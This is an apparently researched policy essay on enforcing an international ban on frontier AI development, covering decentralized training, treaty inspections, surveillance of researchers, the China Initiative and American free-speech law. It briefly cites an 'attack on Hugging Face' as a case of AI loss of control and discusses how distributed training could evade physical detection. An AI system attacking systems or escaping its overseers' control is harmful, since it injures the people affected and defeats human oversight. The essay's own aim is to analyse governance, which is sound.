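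### Training over the internet

A developer can also avoid having one large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that divide a training run among several of their own data centres from communities that pool their chips over the internet. Dividing a run among a company's own data centres makes it only slightly harder to detect, as long as each site is large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The sites would draw an average of more than 800 megawatts each, over eighty times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

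Training over the internet is harder to monitor, and it has advanced quickly. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest such run, for a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps on its own share of the text. The participants then exchanged their updates, compressed more than 146-fold, and continued from the combined result. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, or about half the treaty's ceiling.

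The model trained over the internet scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Meta's model dates from 2023, so internet training had reached a standard almost three years old.

The treaty would cover this kind of run. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so even one participant's chips would exceed the limit. The treaty would in any case count all the networked chips as one cluster. This run would have been easy to find, because the organisers recruited strangers through a public blockchain and exchanged updates through a commercial storage service. A secret group could not advertise for members, which would limit its size.

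Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the frontier models of the time. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. They are still unlikely to catch up this decade, according to the article, because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. A simple extrapolation also suggests that a run spread across 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralized one for the same result.

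Under a ban, however, a training run spread across the internet would only have to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP to break the law. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, once ran fast enough to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is twenty times the treaty's ceiling, though far fewer volunteers would presumably join an illegal project.

Some designs would also make a model hard to seize. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet in which each participant holds only part of the model, so no single participant could surrender or delete all of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically. MIRI would restrict research into such methods, but Lidin and colleagues have already published theirs.

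### Cheating under earlier treaties

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then expanded its own programme, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

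Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had hidden a vast research effort for at least fourteen years after the ban took effect.

The MIRI treaty would have inspectors, and AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than bacteria do. But Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only notable physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips.

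The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. None did so even after the convention's investigators concluded that the air force of Syria, which joined in 2013, had dropped sarin in 2017.

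A government may hesitate to request an inspection because doing so could reveal its intelligence sources or provoke a request in return. An inspection that found nothing would also help a guilty country look innocent. The right to request inspections may still discourage cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

Nuclear inspectors can detect a problem without having the power to make a government let them in. In the early 1990s, the IAEA found that North Korea's declarations did not match samples of its plutonium. When the agency demanded access to two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

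### If Washington and Beijing disagree

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows an inspection only if every member of the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China, the council's first two members, could each block an inspection on their own territory. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

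If both agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host country and the country requesting the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. Each country could receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. With so many buildings able to hold 1,000 chips, inspectors could check only a few well-supported suspicions.

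If the council disagreed, the two governments would have to rely on diplomacy and their own spies. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the draft lets a government with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, the government should try measures such as sanctions first.

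The council would review such an attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. The draft therefore makes a peaceful inspection harder to authorise than an attack. Scher and colleagues could reply that the threat of force gives an innocent government a strong reason to let inspectors in. But such a government might still keep them out to protect military secrets at the same site.

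Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions. The 2003 invasion shows more clearly the danger of acting on a false claim. The United States and Britain justified it by claiming that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but UN inspectors had found no stockpiles before the war, and investigators found none afterwards. A government would have even more trouble proving that it had no hidden AI chips, because a thousand of them fit in an ordinary building.

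MIRI could reduce this danger by adopting the voting rule of the Chemical Weapons Convention. With two members, the council could then stop an inspection only if both voted against it, so the accused country could not block one alone. The limit of 20 inspections a year would be the main protection against harassment.

### Whether a ban would drive the work into hiding

A ban might also make AI development more dangerous by changing who does it. Companies that publish safety reports and let in outside evaluators would obey the law, while a military laboratory might continue in secret. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face because the victim disclosed it and OpenAI could be held to account. A secret laboratory would probably hide such an accident, as the Soviet government did at Sverdlovsk.

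Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think large secret state AI facilities probably do not exist yet but could appear as governments recognise the military value of superintelligence. They also admit that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Supporters reply that much less work would continue under a ban. Most researchers want legal, paid jobs, and investors avoid projects that could send people to prison. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take between ten and a hundred years. Even at 10%, hidden researchers would need nearly 60 years to reduce the compute required by a factor of 625.

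That calculation relies on a guess and a generous assumption. The researchers who continued might be unusually skilled, and a government might give them all the chips it could hide. If a tenth of the effort produced half the progress, the same reduction would take about 12 years.

The threat of prison and the loss of investment should work well against companies and academics. They would do little to stop a state, which can pay its researchers and protect them from prosecution. Whistleblowers are a better check on a secret state project, but the Soviet programme went on for years even though many people knew about it. A small AI project would have fewer people who could expose it.

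A secret project would still have serious disadvantages. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about a thirtieth of the capacity that Epoch AI gives for the largest data centres in late 2025. Its researchers could use everything published before the ban but would learn much less from others afterwards. Without a ban, the same government could build openly, use far more chips and copy its rivals' latest methods. The ban would therefore make matters worse only if the extra carelessness caused by secrecy outweighed the project's slower progress. The Sverdlovsk cover-up shows how secrecy can hide an accident, but not how quickly a secret AI project would advance.

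## How a research ban would be enforced on researchers

Since small clusters of chips can escape detection, a research ban would depend heavily on watching people. Scher lists 28 ways to check that such a ban is working or make violations less likely. Twenty deal with secret projects or organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and most of those 20 involve watching, questioning or rewarding people.

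He has three kinds of violator in mind: a secret state project, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics or small groups who continue the research out of conviction. Enforcers know where to find a company and can compel it to admit an auditor, but they would first have to locate the other two.

### Finding people in secret projects

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and pays people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no fine, so an AI treaty would have to fund its rewards in another way. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and offer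 asylum to informants and their families.

Intelligence agencies could intercept researchers' communications, look for payments for rented chips and talk to people who know the researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview specialists about their work, and each specialist's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Under the draft treaty, officials could also track where these people work. If several leading engineers left their jobs and reported no new employer, they might have retired or joined a secret project.

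Officials with a warrant could search homes, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so there is a fair chance that a search would find evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve such warrants, because national police could be too lenient and foreign police too aggressive.

Scher also includes polygraphs, or lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use on their own staff. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, or 200 for each spy caught. Scher accepts that polygraphs are unreliable but thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to look further. With 200 false alarms for each real one, polygraphs would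 mostly give officials a reason to investigate innocent researchers.

In a sting operation, officials would pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers who wanted to rent chips for one. Researchers who knew about these stings would distrust any unusual job offer, making it harder to staff a real secret project. Honest start-ups working on related subjects would have the same trouble hiring.

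### Monitoring people at declared organisations

Scher's first choice for declared organisations is an AI program that reads all code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that all the code had gone through the program and that nobody had tricked it. The United States and China would also place full-time auditors inside selected organisations.

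Monitoring software could record what researchers do on their work devices. Many companies already use such software to prevent leaks, but the employer oversees it, not an outside inspector. If researchers evaded it, they might have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Under a much milder measure, at least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign statements that nobody was doing banned research.

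Researchers whose work is close to the banned research would register their plans before starting and submit their results before publication. Scher compares registration to the ethics review of experiments on people. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and anyone who skipped it would find it hard to claim they had misunderstood the rules. But he concedes that reviewers would struggle to predict what a project might lead to.

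Some researchers would still discover a forbidden method by accident. The draft treaty would have each government set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. The channel would work only if people who used it were safe from punishment, since a frightened researcher could delete her results or keep them to herself.

Scher orders his methods by a rough balance of benefits and drawbacks, with privacy as only one factor. The table instead starts with the methods that reveal the least about a person's work and private life. This order and some of the estimates of effect are matters of judgement.

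| Method | Intrusiveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | Low | High, including against secret projects |
| Signed statements by employees | Low | Low against a competent cheat |
| Employment tracking | Moderate | Moderate; may show that specialists have disappeared from view |
| Interviews | Moderate | Moderate; depends on honest answers |
| Registration of research plans | Moderate | Good against accidents, poor against secret work |
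| Embedded auditors | Moderate | High inside declared organisations, none elsewhere |
| Review before publication | High | Slows the spread of methods but not their secret use |
| Code review and monitoring software | High | High inside declared organisations, none elsewhere |
| Polygraphs | High | Low |
| Sting operations | Very high | Moderate; deters recruits as well as catching them |
| Searches of homes and computers | Very high | High if officials already have good evidence |

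The most intrusive methods are not always the most effective. A government could give up polygraphs with very little loss to enforcement. Whistleblower rewards would hardly intrude on researchers' privacy and might expose a project that satellites could not find.

Scher warns that bad actors could misuse these powers for "political repression, suppression of legitimate research, surveillance overreach, and security leakage", and that well-meaning officials could do harm by applying the rules badly. He thinks whistleblowing carries little of this risk but other methods would need extremely careful design, most of which he leaves to future work.

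### How many people would be watched

Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the 2,708 contributors named in publications on six models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic that publish no comparable lists. Probably only a few hundred of these people are critical. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

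About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ roughly a million, and between several million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

Suppose officials interview everyone in the chosen group once a year, each interview takes two officials a full day including the paperwork, and an official works 220 days a year.

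| Who is covered | People | Officials needed for interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 45 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 | about 640 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | about 9,100 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | about 91,000 |

A system that covers 5,000 people would resemble the security clearances that governments already require for secret work. Those people work for a few large employers, and inspectors could do most of the monitoring in the office. A system that covers 70,000 people would reach universities in dozens of countries and include students who might attend one conference and then change subject. Monitoring the number of people in the last row of the table would take about as many officials as East Germany's secret police employed. A government would not interview that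 many people, so it would have to rely on software that searched everyone's code and messages.

The definition of restricted research largely determines how many people officials have to watch. The treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book covers methods that students test on very small models, so officials would have to watch closer to 70,000 people than 5,000. A ban limited to work on the largest models could keep the number close to 5,000, but it would miss the small experiments that MIRI wants to stop.

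### How much research would stop

Scher guesses that the ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He offers no model or data for this guess, calls it speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. Legal penalties, lost investment and stigma make a large fall likely, but they are not enough to determine whether 1% or 30% of the research would remain.

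If effort is measured in people, 1% to 10% of the 5,000 company researchers is 50 to 500 people. The upper figure exceeds the number Luan would trust to build a frontier model. So a ban could remove 90% of the researchers and still leave enough talent for a serious project, if the most capable people stayed. Automated research would weaken the guess further.

Paying the best researchers to do other work might be more effective than threatening them. Employing all 5,000 researchers in permitted work at $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year.

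### Earlier restraints on research

Governments and scientists have restrained dangerous research before, usually with far less force. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules that still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scientists accepted both the pause and the rules voluntarily. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

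The American government used its research funding to pause gain-of-function research, so scientists with private money could legally have continued. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing individual projects.

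Mirror life is a closer parallel to superintelligence, because nobody has made either yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria and that funders should refuse to support attempts to do so. Their call had no legal force, but most biologists had little to give up by following it, since mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and offered no great profit.

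The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Participation was voluntary. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those who had received Western grants were less willing to go. This gives some support to paying researchers, although the scientists who applied for grants may have differed from the rest to begin with.

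Asilomar and the mirror-life appeal relied on consent, the Moscow centre on payment, and the gain-of-function pause mainly on control of public funds. None of them used the threat of prison, so they are weak precedents for a criminal ban. They also faced easier conditions than an AI ban would. Biologists in 1975 largely agreed on the danger and could turn to other good problems, whereas AI researchers disagree about the danger and some would give up fortunes by stopping. A government that first persuaded most researchers would need much less coercion, and more of them would be willing to report violations.

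### What the China Initiative did to research

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage for China. In universities, it mostly pursued scientists of Chinese origin for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, was one of those charged. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

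Matthew Olsen, head of the department's national security division, ended the programme in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under one name had helped create the impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also acknowledged complaints of a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists. Senator Chuck Grassley (2022) objected in a letter that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure is a reason to investigate espionage, but it does not justify prosecuting professors over grant forms.

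Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2023. The questions covered the respondents' feelings about working in the United States and their plans:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 35% felt unwelcome in the country.
- 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 65% worried about collaborating with China.
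- 86% thought it had become harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier.
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45% of those who had held federal grants now wished to avoid applying for them.

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

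These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Hostility outside work also contributed, since 83% had been insulted in a non-professional setting during the previous year. The survey had no comparison group, unlike a survey of 1,949 scientists by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reported that 51% of the scientists of Chinese descent in that second survey felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with about 12% of the others.

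Publication records give firmer evidence that research suffered. From 2018 the NIH also asked universities to investigate scientists over undisclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of those who had worked with colleagues in China fell by 2.1% in medical and life-science journals relative to the other group, and citations to that work fell by about 10%. The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic, but the study could not fully separate the effects of the investigations from the later effects of Covid.

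By July 2021, publicly disclosed NIH investigations had involved 214 scientists, equal to 0.6% of the group with Chinese collaborators. Many unaccused scientists seem to have changed their behaviour. In interviews, several told Jia and colleagues that they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions, although such projects were legal.

According to Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, the number of China-born scientists leaving the United States rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left moved to China. The number had already been rising for years, so the China Initiative probably caused only part of the increase.

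This evidence partly supports Scher's guess, because it suggests that a few investigations can change how a large profession behaves. But it also suggests that a ban would deter much permitted research. A scientist who feared mistakes on grant forms could avoid the forms by giving up federal money. If it were unclear what a research ban covered, researchers could be safe only by leaving the subject entirely, including the safety research the ban is meant to protect.

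Officials worried about secret Chinese projects would probably look hardest at researchers with ties to China, even though a ban would select people by skill, which ought to be fairer than selecting them by ancestry. In *China Initiative 2.0*, Seth (June 2026) reported that a former federal prosecutor saw a "large uptick" in investigations of China-linked researchers, most of which had not led to charges.

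Experts who testify for the accused may also have reason to fear retaliation. UDN's *美重啟中國計畫*, a Taiwanese summary of American press reports from May 2026, says that Roger Innes, a biologist at Indiana University, testified that a fungus a Chinese researcher had brought into the United States was a common laboratory material. Officials later sealed his laboratory, which he called retaliation. The university said the Department of Agriculture had asked for the closure, but the department denied it. Courts applying a research ban would depend on testimony like his, because few judges could tell for themselves whether a new algorithm was dangerous.

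### Researchers without independent courts

American courts corrected some of these errors. A federal judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and the university later agreed to rehire him. A researcher in China could expect much less help from the courts, which answer to the Communist Party and convict more than 99% of defendants.

China has already imprisoned a scientist for dangerous research. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Few scientists defended his experiment, but the trial was closed, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. A secret trial over a forbidden algorithm would be even harder to assess, because prosecutors could argue that publishing the evidence would spread the method. A government could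 use such a charge against a critic who works in AI.

Some of the treaty's safeguards would also fail in such a country. A researcher cannot safely reveal her government's secret project in an interview that the government supervises. If the host country must consent to an international judge, it may accept one it expects to be lenient.

Moving abroad might not protect her either. The draft would give the United States and China all the information the treaty's technical body receives, unfiltered, which could include where researchers work. Olsen's speech described how Chinese officials had pressed people in America to return to China, in one case by threatening a man's daughter and bringing his elderly father from China to warn him. A list of Chinese-born AI researchers and their employers would make such pressure easier. The asylum clause covers whistleblowers and their families, but not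 researchers who flee false accusations.

Supporters can answer that an authoritarian government can already watch and imprison its scientists without a treaty, and that whistleblower protection would give some of them a way out. The treaty would still put scientists in more danger if it gave such a government foreign help in finding them and an internationally recognised crime to charge them with. It could reduce that danger by keeping names and addresses out of the shared reports, letting researchers choose to be interviewed in a neutral country, and forbidding members to extradite an accused person unless an independent court had examined the evidence.

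## Whether a research ban is compatible with free speech and academic freedom

An American researcher charged under a ban could ask an independent court to strike it down. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts do not let a treaty override the Constitution. The United States could therefore sign the MIRI treaty and still be unable to enforce all of it at home. Courts would be most likely to strike down the parts that cover publishing and teaching.

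### Three rules of American speech law

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that forbids speech before publication, and American courts presume it is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the government asked the Court to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Two justices wrote that they would allow such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lower courts have since used those words as the test.

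A law that punishes people after they publish is not a prior restraint, but courts still apply strict scrutiny if it depends on what was said. The government must show that it has a compelling reason and that the law restricts no more speech than necessary. A law that applies regardless of content, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night, only has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important reason and a reasonable fit between the law and that reason.

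Conduct gets less protection than speech. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government wanted to preserve draft cards regardless of what burning them expressed. If conduct expresses nothing, the government usually needs only a rational reason to restrict it.

Under these rules, a ban on research papers starts from a weak legal position. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that if the government enforced a system for classifying AI research as secret, it would impose prior restraints of the most suspect kind. Their conclusion carries extra weight because Scher also helped write the MIRI treaty.

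### The hydrogen bomb article

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin once stopped a magazine from publishing technical information, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was secret by law and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

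Judge Robert Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. Because of this "disparity of risk", he forbade publication of the technical passages until a full trial.

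Supporters of a research ban make the same argument about superintelligence. Warren's reading of "immediate" also helps them, because he accepted that speeding up another country's weapons programme was immediate harm, even though any attack would come much later.

However, the ruling has little authority, because it was one trial judge's provisional order and no other court has to follow it. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, other newspapers published the information while the case was on appeal, so the government gave up, and The Progressive printed the article in November 1979. The appeal became moot, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

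Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. That is harder to say of AI, because whether a limit on training can last depends on how quickly methods improve. Outsiders can estimate that speed only if researchers publish their methods, so a government that kept them secret would be hiding some of the evidence for and against its own ban.

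### Computer code as speech

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other scientists. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, his program or his plain-English instructions, though it later exempted the paper. Putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could read it.

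Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). He wanted to publish his program's source code, the text that programmers write and read. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and an unsuccessful applicant could not go to court.

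Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to explain ideas, but thought most people want encryption code for what it does. He therefore saw exporting it as more like exporting a machine than publishing an article.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules the following January. Lawyers can still cite the decision's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

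The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The government let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form if it contained the restricted code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that holding still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

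Junger's victory was only partial. The judges said courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to prove the harm was real, "not merely conjectural". Because the export rules had just changed, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether they were lawful. Since then, as Mark and Scher point out, courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of its function. One court allowed the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

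### Expert help to banned groups

The Supreme Court came closest to approving a ban on teaching in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The government had designated both as terrorist groups, and federal law made it a crime to give such groups "training" or "expert advice or assistance".

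The Court voted six to three to uphold the law as it applied to this teaching, although it agreed that the law restricted speech because of its content. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or make the group look legitimate. The government did not have to prove that these particular lessons would lead to an attack.

Mark and Scher see *Holder* as useful for defending restrictions on AI, because the Court accepted a future danger as a justification. They think the case applies better to AI-assisted biological weapons than to loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. But the law in *Holder* covered only help given in coordination with a listed group, and the Court said it was not deciding whether Congress could restrict independent speech. That law is therefore much closer to a rule against advising a named secret AI project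 abroad than to a rule against publishing a method for anyone to read.

### Nuclear, patent and encryption secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is the strongest American precedent for secrecy in research. It covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and much about nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, even a private scientist who has never seen a government document. Disclosing it is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe that the disclosure will do either.

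Mark and Scher recommend the Act as a model for AI, and it shows that Congress can claim control over privately discovered ideas. Warren said the most vital difference between his case and the Pentagon Papers case was that his involved such a statute. No comparable statute covers AI, and Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass one, because courts no longer let agencies claim such large powers under old or vague laws.

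The parallel is weaker in other respects. The bomb had already destroyed two cities when Congress passed the Act, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The government had kept bomb design secret from the start, but thousands of people already know and use the methods of frontier AI. A bomb-maker also needs rare materials that governments can guard, while many AI experiments need only a few chips. Courts have hardly tested the Act, because prosecutors avoid trials that might reveal more secrets. *The Progressive* remains the only case in which a judge directly considered whether the "born secret" rule violates free speech.

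Nuclear secrecy began early in 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues chose, without any law requiring it, to withhold results that might help Germany. Mark and Scher recount that one of the unpublished papers showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Keeping one result secret may therefore have made a real difference, and it raised no question of censorship because the scientists did it voluntarily.

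The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a weaker parallel. If a defence agency finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and an inventor who disobeys can go to prison. The order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. Several thousand orders are usually in force. The Act covers private inventions as well as government ones. It also lets the inventor claim compensation, and a research ban could usefully do the same. But the Act affects only people who apply for a patent, so it does not stop other researchers from posting new training methods online.

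In 1978 the government imposed an order under this Act on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. It withdrew the order within weeks, after his university protested.

The old controls on encryption resemble a ban on AI methods more closely, because mathematical ideas and software are easy to copy. But the controls are a poor precedent for a ban's supporters, since the government gave up most of them after judges began to rule against it. They were also milder than the MIRI treaty would be, because Americans could study encryption and discuss it with one another, and printed books were exempt.

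Officials have been cautious about controlling published AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some very large models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

### How courts might treat four acts

American courts would probably accept much of a ban on training but little of a ban on publishing or teaching:

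| Act | Likely legal status | What the government would have to show | Chance of upholding a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a large experiment | Conduct | A rational reason, or an important one if the experiment counts as expressive | Good |
| Publishing a training method | Speech, restricted for its content | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage to stop publication; strict scrutiny for later punishment | Poor |
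| Releasing model weights | Unsettled | Probably an important reason, if courts focus on what the weights do | Fair |
| Teaching a course | Speech, restricted for its content | Strict scrutiny, with more deference if the students belong to a listed group | Poor, except for listed groups |

A court would probably uphold a ceiling on training compute that covered large training runs of every kind. Such a ceiling would apply regardless of what researchers hoped to find out, much like safety rules for explosives or dangerous microbes. Opponents could answer that scientists cannot publish the results of experiments they are forbidden to run. The First Amendment can also limit how the government regulates the tools of speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

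The opponents' argument is much stronger against a ban on small experiments. Testing a new optimiser on one computer endangers nobody. The government would forbid it only because of what the researcher might learn and tell others, which is close to forbidding the idea itself.

Suppose the mathematician who halves the compute needed for training wants to publish her method. The government's lawyers could use Warren's argument about the disparity of risk, because one more gain in efficiency might let somebody build a system that kills everyone.

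Her lawyers would reply that the harm is neither direct nor immediate, because somebody would first have to read the paper, obtain the chips, train a dangerous model and lose control of it. Many papers make training more efficient, so a court that accepted the government's argument for hers would have trouble rejecting it for the rest. Mark and Scher acknowledge that no clear precedent lets the government restrain speech because of a speculative risk, even one of extinction. The attack on Hugging Face gives the government better evidence of loss of control than it had when they wrote, but the attack killed nobody and no published paper caused it, so on this evidence she should win.

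A narrower rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge. The government could keep a short, precise list of dangerous methods and submit its evidence on each one to a judge. If it required approval before publication, the procedure would need clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and a quick appeal to a court, as *Bernstein* shows. The MIRI treaty would let officials repeatedly extend the 30 days they have to review a training run. If they could extend reviews of research papers in the same way, the system would share a fault with the old encryption rules. A ban on research that "materially" advances superintelligence could also be challenged as too vague, because researchers could not know in advance what was illegal.

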